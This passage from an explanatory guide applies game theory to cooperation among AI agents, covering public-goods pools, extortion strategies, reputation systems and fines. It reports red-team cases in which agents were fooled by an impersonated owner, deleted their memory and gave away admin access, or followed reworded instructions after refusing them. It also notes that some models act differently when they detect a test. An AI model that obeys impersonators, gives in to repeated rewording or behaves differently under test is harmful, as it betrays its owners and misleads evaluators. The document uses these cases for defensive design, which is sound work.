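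Experiments on people offer some support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, both get nothing. Henrich and colleagues found that average offers by Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that paired people from different cultures also found that they cooperated less than people from the same culture. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this lower cooperation as weak evidence because distrust of strangers alone could explain it.

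As a remedy, it proposes that developers agree on compatible training or bargaining procedures early, before anyone can tell whom a given procedure will favour. At that stage they face something closer to a pure coordination problem, which they can solve by talking. The argument is sound but limited, because it rests on game theory and analogy rather than tests of AI systems. Designers can still use it to look for a warning sign, an agent that bargains well with copies of itself but badly with other developers' agents.

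### Compute the gain from defecting

The next step is to work out how much each agent could gain by switching from cooperation to its best alternative while the rest keep cooperating. In the pool, the gain is 6 units a round. The alternatives should include actions that the rules forbid, since an unenforced ban leaves the gain unchanged. They should also include proposals to change the rules, such as the performance contest that the Rust agent bent in its own favour.

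People who run an arrangement belong on the list too. When all five agents contribute, the organiser has 100 units to hand out. The organiser could report only 90 and keep 10, which is more than any member gains by withholding. Each member would receive 18 units instead of 20 and might never know.

An agent that withholds its contribution gains more the longer the others take to notice. Suppose the other four agents permanently stop contributing once they notice, so that the withholder gets 10 units a round instead of 20. If they notice after one round, it has gained 6 units and starts losing 10 a round. If they notice after three, it has gained 18 and comes out ahead unless at least two more rounds follow. Two arrangements with identical payoffs can therefore differ greatly in how tempting they are to exploit, solely because members see one another's contributions sooner in one than in the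 other.

### Ask who can enter, copy or impersonate

These calculations assume that each agent counts once. Suppose instead that the organiser gives an equal share to every registered account, and that an exploiter who contributes nothing can register any number of accounts. The extra accounts bring no units of their own. The other four agents contribute 10 units each, so the pot is 80 units after doubling.

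| Exploiter's accounts | Exploiter's total | Each contributor's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 16 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 58 | 8 |

With four accounts, the exploiter takes everything that cooperation produces, and with more than four, the contributors would be better off without the pool. A fine of 7 units for withholding would not help much if the exploiter could abandon an account before paying.

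AI agents widen this opening because software is so easy to copy. Anthropic points out that anyone can fork or repurpose an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in its first weeks.

In their own study, 20 invited researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines. One attacker impersonated an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name on the chat platform Discord. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent compared account numbers and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the attacker administrative access. Storing the owner's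 permanent account number in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but agents that work across several platforms may not always have a stable identifier to check.

Another researcher attacked the rules instead, by persuading an agent to help write a constitution for its chat server and keeping the power to edit it. The researcher later added a list of banned members and "holidays" with special instructions. The agent removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It refused the holiday instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. It also sent the constitution to other agents without being asked.

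Shapira and colleagues had disregarded the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people contact such agents. They also set out to prove that vulnerabilities exist and did not estimate how often attacks succeed. Several researchers failed at impersonation before one found the private channel. Designers should expect this, because an exploiter can keep trying until something works. The practical questions are how an agent knows whom it is dealing with, whether that knowledge carries over to a new conversation, and who can edit the rules.

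### Check whether cooperation would last

An arrangement that can't be exploited today may become exploitable as its members change their strategies. Theorists study this with replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that do better than average become more common. The model isn't limited to natural selection, because strategies spread in a similar way when firms copy successful competitors or developers keep whichever version of an agent scores best.

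Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with the payoffs in the first table. After each round, the same two agents meet again with probability 0.9 (the continuation probability, δ), so a match lasts ten rounds on average. One strategy always cooperates and another always defects. A third, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other agent's last move. The strategies' average earnings per match are as follows.

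| | Against always cooperate | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Unconditional cooperators can't defend themselves. A single defector among them earns 50 while they earn 30, so others copy it until cooperation is gone. A population of Tit-for-Tat players resists defection because a lone defector among them earns only 14.

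When no defector is around, unconditional cooperators earn as much as Tit-for-Tat players, so their share of the population can grow by chance. Once it passes four-ninths, a new defector earns more than 30 and begins to spread. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this an indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer makes it possible for another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. In real organisations, the share of unconditional cooperators may grow faster than it would by chance, because checking a partner's record takes time and money. After years without cheating, agents that stop checking will do slightly better than those that continue.

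Cooperation can recover after the collapse. Among defectors, Tit-for-Tat players do better than average once they make up more than one-seventeenth of the population, because they earn so much from one another. Simulations going back to the 1980s accordingly show cycles of cooperation and defection.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this weakness is general. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once established, it earns more than any small group of newcomers with a different strategy. A pure strategy makes no random choices. Any cooperative strategy has variants that behave identically when playing with it and differ only in situations that never arise there. For example, unconditional cooperation behaves just like Tit-for-Tat among Tit-for-Tat players. The established strategy can't earn more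 than such a variant, so it isn't evolutionarily stable. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later theorists proved a broader result, that a harmless newcomer can lead a population out of any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof puts no limit on how sophisticated the strategies are, so it applies to smarter agents too.

If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Another mistake can leave them both defecting. In a very long match, no matter how rare the mistakes are, they average 2.25, the same as two players who choose each move by tossing a coin. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists this sensitivity to mistakes among the known weaknesses of Tit-for-Tat.

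A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift recovers better. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperating. But against a permanent defector, the strategy cooperates every other round, so the defector alternately earns 5 and 1. With δ at 0.9, the defector earns about 31 a match, just above the 30 that each of two cooperators earns, so it can invade.

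Mistakes can also protect cooperation. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that when errors are always possible, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every history. Errors bring about the situations in which otherwise identical strategies behave differently, so those strategies no longer earn the same payoff. This suggests that an organiser could occasionally stage a defection to find members that have stopped responding to defection before a real exploiter does.

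The theory shows that no strategy can sustain cooperation forever on its own. It doesn't establish how long cooperation lasts between collapses, and some human commons have lasted for centuries with the help of rules the model doesn't include. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the level of cooperation depends largely on how new strategies arise, so updating existing agents matters as much to a designer as admitting new ones.

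### Look for a partner that can extort

Tit-for-Tat never earns more than its opponent in a match, apart from the effects of the last round or an error, and for a long time theorists assumed that no simple strategy could reliably claim an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that this was wrong. Their extorter looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability. For an extortion factor of 3, one such strategy is:

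| Previous round | Extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. The extorter switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run the two switches must happen equally often, so the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in 4. Its average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11, or about 3.73. The opponent gets (7 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 11, or about 1.91. Compared with the payoff of 1 each would get if both defected, the extorter gains 2.73 and the opponent gains 0.91, a third as much.

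The same ratio holds whatever the opponent does. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the long-run shares of rounds described by the first three rows of the table. In the long run, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so (2/13)*a* + (1/2)*b* = (7/26)*c*, or 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*. The extorter's average gain over mutual defection is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the opponent's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times the opponent's gain from the extorter's leaves −4*a* − 13*b* + 7*c*, which is zero by the previous equation. The opponent's choices can change *a*, *b* and *c*, but the equation still holds. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent. They call these strategies "zero-determinant", after the mathematics in their version of the proof.

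The opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much. An agent that keeps adjusting its play to earn more therefore tends to end up cooperating fully. In numerical experiments with a factor of 5, Press and Dyson found that such learners always ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 while the extorter earned 3.94, though they did not prove that this happens in every case. An AI agent tuned to maximise its own reward without modelling the other agent is a learner of this kind.

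The opponent can also refuse to be extorted and defect. Against the extorter with factor 3, permanent refusal lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter might notice and relent, which turns the match into an ultimatum game. It won't change the behavior of an extorter that has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention.

Extortion is easy to miss in an audit. When an extortionate agent plays a full cooperator, about 82% of all moves are cooperative, and the two agents together earn 5.64 a round out of a possible 6. An auditor who counted cooperative moves would probably judge the arrangement healthy. The auditor can detect the extortion by comparing how much each agent gains over mutual defection, especially if one agent's gain stays a fixed multiple of the other's as both rise and fall.

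Laboratory experiments with people have had mixed results. An experiment by Hilbe and colleagues appeared to refute the prediction that people give in to extorters, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion did better than generosity.

### How far generosity rescues cooperation

The main reply is that extortion does badly once it spreads. When two extorters with factor 3 meet, each must gain three times as much as the other, so both gain nothing. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes this point, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones.

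*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies replace extortionate ones. An extorter takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while a generous player accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. The generous player rewards cooperation fully and punishes defection only mildly, so it never outscores its opponent. But generous players do well with one another, and in a large population this outweighs their occasional losses to defectors. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

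Stewart and Plotkin prove that, when differences in payoff affect copying only slightly, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement in a population of *N* agents only if its loss is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) times its opponent's. This limit is 1.97 times for 100 agents and 1.5 times for five, so a generous strategy must be less forgiving in a small group to resist replacement. In the smallest populations they simulated, generous strategies almost vanished and extorters thrived.

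The reply protects cooperation in large populations where agents meet others using the same strategy and copy successful strategies, but much less where those conditions fail. A dominant platform that deals with thousands of small sellers never faces another platform using its strategy, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. A market with three or four large AI providers may be too small for generous strategies to prevail. Even the robust generous strategies resist only rivals that would earn more, so nearly identical strategies can still replace them by random drift. The proofs also cover only pairs of agents. In the five-agent pool, a generous agent can't punish one withholder without withholding from everyone.

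The payoffs may change as well. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) models players who inherit and alter their payoffs along with their strategies. In the simplest game, a cooperator bears a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. The benefit starts at 3 and the cost at 1, and in one set of simulations every extra unit of cost adds 1.25 to the benefit. If the cost reaches 5, the benefit is 8. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 3 instead of 2, but defecting saves a player 5 instead of 1. Cooperative players evolved toward higher benefits and costs until defection took over.

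The collapse depends on costs rising along with benefits, because cooperation survived when only benefits rose. A designer should recalculate the gain from defecting whenever members of a successful arrangement want to invest more in it.

Theory also does not supply a strategy that a designer can simply install in every agent. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well across diverse conditions.

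### What AI agents do in experiments

The theory treats strategies as fixed rules, but AI agents built on language models may behave differently. Four experiments test exploitable weaknesses like those described above, though none measures how often deployed systems fail.

Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that a committed minority of AI agents can overturn a convention the rest of the population has already settled on. A convention is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by abandoning it alone. But a group that refuses to follow it can change what the others expect and draw them to a different one. In an arrangement with open registration, one owner could supply the whole minority. The finding is about conventions, where agents want to match one another, so it does not show that a minority could also turn defectors into cooperators.

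Li and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, cooperate less than models that answer directly. This fits the five-agent pool, where an agent that calculates correctly will withhold, and in the benchmark CoopEval, current models defect in single-shot dilemmas. An arrangement that worked with older models may therefore have depended on their failure to work out that withholding was to their advantage. But defecting gives the higher payoff in a single round with strangers, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a partner it expects to meet again.

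Anthropic tested whether agents notice a liar. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict honest reports, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A real exploiter would be harder to catch, because it could tell the truth until a lie would benefit it most.

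Agents that distrusted every unusual report would be safer from the lying scout but worse at combining what each of them knows. In a related test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

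The jammed job queue, with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, shows how the steps fit together. Sending one more request took an agent almost no effort and might have brought its job forward, so each agent stood to gain from flooding the queue. A limit on requests per account would remove that gain only if agents could not open more accounts. Those figures come from one run, and the agents were all versions of Claude. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different makers and different information. They may be less likely to jam a queue all at once, but more likely to have incompatible ideas about how to share it.

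## Using repeated dealings and reputation

An agent that floods a shared queue today may need the other agents to hold back tomorrow. If they can respond to what it did, it loses something by flooding, even without a fine. The prospect of future dealings is often the easiest remedy for a social dilemma because it needs no outside authority. It works only if agents expect to meet again, or expect their next partner to know how they behaved.

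### When the same agents meet again

Suppose the five-agent pool runs for many rounds, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. All five agents contribute until someone withholds, and then they all withhold for good. An agent that always contributes expects 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, which adds up to 20/(1 − δ). An agent that withholds gets 26 once and 10 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good if

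20/(1 − δ) ≥ 26 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 20 ≥ 26 − 16δ, so δ must be at least 0.375. At that value the game lasts 1.6 rounds on average, so even a short relationship can sustain cooperation. The threat to stop is credible because once the others have stopped, withholding is each agent's best choice.

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone published it. If agents are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, provided each agent gets more from it on average than it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff low. In the pool, an agent can always secure 10 by withholding.

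Some of these patterns are unfair, and a stable arrangement can include a permanent exploiter. Suppose four agents contribute every round, the fifth never does, and everyone stops for good if one of the four withholds. The four get 16 each per round and the fifth gets 26. If one of the four withholds, it gets 22 once and 10 a round after that, so it does at least as well by continuing to contribute if δ is at least 0.5.

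Universal withholding also remains an equilibrium for any δ. Repetition therefore makes the pool resemble a stag hunt, and agents still need confidence that the others will start cooperating.

### When defections go unnoticed

The calculation so far assumes that everyone sees who withheld. Suppose instead that the others notice an act of withholding with probability *q*. Withholding once still gains an agent 6 units. If the others notice, it loses 10 units in every later round, and those losses add up to 10δ/(1 − δ) on average. Contributing therefore pays if

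*q* ≥ 0.6(1 − δ)/δ

The others need to notice only about 7% of defections when δ is 0.9, but 60% when δ is 0.5. A designer who can't improve monitoring may be able to get the same effect by making the relationship last longer.

False alarms make permanent punishment expensive. If the members wrongly conclude in 5% of rounds that someone withheld, and δ is 0.9, a contributor can expect about 169 units over the whole game instead of 200. A gentler rule is to stop contributing for a few rounds and then resume, but shorter punishments require better detection. These are the minimum detection rates when there are no false alarms:

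| Rounds without contributions after a defection | Detection needed if δ = 0.9 | Detection needed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Impossible |
| 3 | 25% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| All later rounds | 7% | 60% |

When δ is 0.9, a group that catches a quarter of defections can deter them by suspending cooperation for three rounds, so a false alarm interrupts cooperation instead of ending it permanently. Suspensions longer than a few rounds add almost no deterrence when δ is 0.5, because the game will probably be over by then.

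### When partners change

Many agents rarely meet the same partner twice. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation sustained by repetition fell sharply among language models once their partners varied. The alternative is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

Theorists study reputation with the donation game, in which a donor can help a recipient at a cost *c* to itself, giving the recipient a larger benefit *b*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. If donors help only recipients with a clean record, an agent that helps gives up *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, and this exchange then repeats. Helping is worthwhile if δ*b* is at least *c*, where δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff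 relative to the current one. If *b* is three times *c*, δ must be at least one third. The condition is the same whether everyone sees every action or each recipient truthfully reports what its donor did. Even when the condition holds, everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium.

Whether reputation keeps out defectors depends partly on how agents are scored. The simplest rule, image scoring, raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers it when it refuses. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that helping only those with good scores can keep out defectors if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the chance of knowing the recipient's score, exceeds what the helper gives up. But an agent that refuses to help a defector lowers its own score, while an agent that always helps does not. Once enough agents help everyone, defectors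 can return.

Rules based on standing avoid the problem by taking into account whom the donor was facing. The table gives the verdict on a donor that was in good standing beforehand.

| Donor's action | Recipient's standing | Image scoring | Rules based on standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Varies between rules |

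Theorists have found eight rules of this type, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation robustly. All of them allow an agent in good standing to refuse a recipient in bad standing without losing its own good standing. A platform that publishes only the number of times an agent has refused to cooperate is using image scoring, so an agent that punishes an exploiter by refusing to cooperate damages its own reputation. To apply a standing rule, the platform has to record who the other party was and that party's standing at the time. Tewolde and colleagues note that people's behaviour seems to fit image scoring better, so a platform with human users may have to explain why a refusal was justified.

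Even the leading eight depend on agents agreeing on one another's reputations. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Hilbe and colleagues (2018), who found that these rules can become unstable when observers have different, noisy information. Suppose one agent refuses to help another it believes is a defector. An observer who believes the second agent is honest will then think worse of the first, and the disagreement spreads to judgments of other agents. A shared public record prevents this spread, although an error in the record misleads everyone.

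### Reputation in groups

An agent in the pool can't refuse one member without refusing them all. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rules sustain cooperation in such groups. It models a large population that forms random groups of three, and assumes everyone shares the same view of each agent's reputation. With a multiplier of 2 and errors in 2% of actions and judgements, 656 combinations of rule and strategy sustained some cooperation. The best 128 earned over 91% of the maximum gain, and only these still sustained cooperation when the multiplier fell to 1.1.

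Under all 128 of these combinations, an agent must contribute if every other member has a good reputation. An agent in good standing must withhold if exactly one of the others has a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues call this "all good, help; one bad, halt", and found a similar pattern in groups of four. The strictness is surprising because it also punishes innocent members, but a more tolerant agent would keep benefiting the exploiter.

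The rule allows cooperation less often as groups grow. If 10% of the population has a bad reputation, the other four members of a group of five will all have good reputations 66% of the time. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen will all have good reputations only 14% of the time. An exploiter could also join a group just to stop its members from cooperating. Choosing members carefully, or dividing a large group into small ones, would help more than making the rule stricter.

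Recovery can also fail. In 12 of the 128 combinations, if the share of agents with good reputations falls below a tipping point, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation, because an agent in bad standing rarely meets enough good partners to restore its own. The collapse didn't occur when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations not much more often than they wrongly assigned good ones. Wei and colleagues suggest giving agents a fair chance to recover, which a designer could do by letting old offences expire.

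Language models don't apply such rules by default. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, to judge actions in a three-player game. Given only the game and the players' reputations, the models mostly approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection, much like image scoring. Hints about justified punishment made them more accepting of it, but they still approved of withholding cooperation from a group with one bad member in only a minority of cases. An operator who lets a model assign reputations should write the rule down and test whether the model follows it.

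### When an agent can change its name

Reputation doesn't deter an agent that can discard it. If newcomers to the pool start in good standing and agents can change names without penalty, an agent can withhold every round, return under a new name, and get 26 units each time instead of 20. Removing this gain requires a penalty of at least 6 units for each re-entry. The penalty must be larger if withholding sometimes goes unnoticed. If the others catch half of all withholding, the agent needs a new name only half as often, so the penalty for each re-entry must be at least 12 units.

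In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem when online auctions and discussion groups were new. They describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in a support group. After the group found her out, she joined several others with new stories. Groups deceived in this way became suspicious of all newcomers.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 2 while its victim loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. If names are permanent, players can keep nearly everyone cooperating by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, but this strategy fails if players can take new names for free.

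One alternative is for everyone to defect after any defection by anyone. In theory this deters name changes, but a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick found a more robust arrangement, in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. When 10% of players leave each round, an established player has to defect against a newcomer about 58% of the time. A player with a good record then has no reason to abandon it, because starting over under a new name would mean being treated as a newcomer again.

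The dues reduce average payoffs from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Dues take less obvious forms in real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers trading cards for the game Magic by post had to send theirs first.

An entry fee is simpler, and wastes nothing if the organiser shares the money among the members. But a fee large enough to deter the rich from defecting keeps out the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a wealthy player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee has to be around 100 to stop the wealthy player from defecting for a gain of 1, but a poor player who stays for ten rounds gains only 10 from joining. Similarly, a well-funded company could treat the price of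 new agent accounts as a business expense, while a small competitor couldn't afford even one.

### Identifiers and records for AI agents

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person a single identifier per community that they can never replace. Other members can trust a newcomer who has one, because that person can't have been thrown out before. Someone who refuses to get one may still take part, but others will treat them with suspicion.

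The identifier doesn't have to reveal its owner. A trusted intermediary can issue it with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the envelope. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can now prove that the name is genuine, but the intermediary doesn't know what it is. Using the name immediately might reveal the applicant's identity through the timing, so waiting for a random period is safer.

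AI agents will need something similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that safe interactions will require infrastructure outside the agents as well as good properties within them, and cites a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The main difficulty in adapting the older scheme is deciding who gets an identifier. Giving one to each running agent would limit nobody, because people can copy software freely. Giving one to each principal would work better, though a company could still get around the limit by setting up subsidiaries.

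The record also has to identify the model behind the agent, because an owner can replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name. A reputation earned by a careful model may then pass to a reckless one. Recording the model version with each action would let others notice the change, but it would also reveal more to them about the owner's business.

A standing rule can threaten privacy because it requires information about who dealt with whom, and a complete record of those dealings could expose a company's suppliers or a patient's doctors. Friedman and Resnick warn that support groups for people with AIDS could not function without anonymity. Separate identifiers for separate communities limit the exposure, but they also let an agent expelled from one community start afresh in the next. The theory does not determine how widely a bad reputation should follow an agent, so the designer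 has to decide.

### What language models do with reputations

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first tests of indirect reciprocity among language models. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds of the donor game, in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No agent ever donated to one that had donated to it. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

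On average, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. But cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the theory that both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves. Showing donors only one round of history weakened cooperation for Claude and eliminated Gemini's modest gains.

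All three models are long out of date, and each population consisted of copies of a single model. Zhu and colleagues have since tested eight other models, also mostly superseded, in a donation game where recipients could publicly comment on how donors had treated them. The researchers prompted the agents to pursue their own long-term interest.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
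|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, never cooperated when nobody would hear about their choices. This qualifies the earlier finding that reasoning models cooperate less than others. Reasoning models seem to respond more closely to incentives, so they are worse partners in a single encounter but often good ones when their reputation is at stake. Results for Qwen3 and Gemini varied widely across the five runs, so their averages are rough.

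When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse than with written comments. This suggests that a rating system for AI agents should give reasons as well as scores.

The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions against relying on experiments like these. The classic games probably appear in models' training data, small changes of wording can alter models' behaviour, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A model may also appear cooperative because it lacks the strategic ability to work out how it could gain by defecting. The results help identify which features of a reputation system matter, but they are much less reliable for predicting how a real market would behave.

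### Copies of one model

If all five members of the pool are copies of one model, each has reason to expect the others to choose as it does. Suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence about theirs and believes each of the others will match it with probability *p*. It expects 4 + 16*p* from contributing and 26 − 16*p* from withholding, so it contributes if *p* is above about 69%. Copies that reason this way could cooperate in a single round without reputation.

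Decision theorists dispute this reasoning. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copies to do anything, and whatever the others choose, withholding still yields 6 more. The view a model acts on may depend on its training, so a designer shouldn't assume that copies will cooperate.

Agents' similarity can also make them fail together. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had all settled on the same strategy defected simultaneously, and their rewards fell sharply. Anthropic describes the result in one sentence and doesn't explain the timing. Each agent may have made the same calculation about when cooperation would stop benefiting it.

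Such failures undermine the threat that sustains cooperation, since that threat assumes one agent defects while the others are cooperating and able to respond. Suppose each of five agents defects by mistake in one round out of 20. If their mistakes are independent, all five will defect together about once in 3.2 million rounds. If they are identical copies that make the same mistakes, all five will defect together once in 20 rounds.

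Copies of a model also complicate reputation. If one copy cheats, the others are probably capable of it, so it makes sense to lower the standing of them all. This gives the developer a strong reason to prevent cheating, but it also means that an attacker who manipulates one copy can ruin the reputation of thousands. Using several different models makes it less likely that all the agents will fail at once, but they may trust one another less than copies would.

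### Signs of failure

The most predictable warning is cooperation that falls as a contract nears its end. In the pool, an agent no longer benefits from contributing once it thinks the chance of another round has dropped below 37.5%. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in it. Nobody then has a reason to contribute in the round before, since that can't affect what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate in games with a known end, even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating.

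If contracts end by lottery instead of on a fixed date, agents cannot plan for a last round. Agents also have a reason to protect their reputations to the end if a good name keeps some value after its owner leaves. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which departing agents can sell their names. However, the highest bidder may be an exploiter.

Name changes are harder to spot, because a successful one looks like one member leaving and another joining. An operator can check how often an account's last recorded action is a defection. If accounts that disappear are much more likely than others to have just defected, their owners are probably returning under new names. A sudden rise in new accounts after a crackdown also suggests this.

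False reviews can hide both problems. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience, and with most models they still earned more than the attackers. Two attackers are a mild test, however, because one owner can register hundreds of accounts. Praise exchanged within a small cluster of accounts deserves suspicion, especially if agents outside it report something different.

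A record with almost no complaints doesn't necessarily show that a trader is reliable. In eBay's early years, its founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade went badly, because many feared that the other party would retaliate. One buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to post a bad review.

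## Using monitoring and sanctions

A bad reputation reduces an agent's future business, so it has little effect on an agent that expects none. A sanction takes something from the agent now. It can therefore work among strangers or in a last round, if someone sees the defection and can impose the penalty.

### How large the fine has to be

In the five-agent pool, withholding gains an agent 6 units whatever the others do. Suppose the organiser detects a withholder with probability *q* and fines it *F* units. The withholder then loses *qF* on average, so contributing is at least as good if

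*q* × *F* ≥ 6

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 25% | 24 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 5% | 120 |

A group can monitor less if it raises the fine, as the economist Gary Becker argued about crime in 1968. If the organiser checks one randomly chosen member each round, it catches a withholder 20% of the time and needs a fine of 30. Checking one member every other round halves the chance of catching a withholder to 10%, so the fine must double to 60.

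The organiser may be unable to collect a fine of 60 units. A withholder ends the round with 26 units if everyone else contributes. If the fine can't exceed that amount, the organiser has to detect at least 23% of defections to deter withholding. If nobody else contributes, a withholder has only 10 units to lose, and the organiser has to detect 60%. A fine limited to the round's earnings is therefore weakest when cooperation has already broken down.

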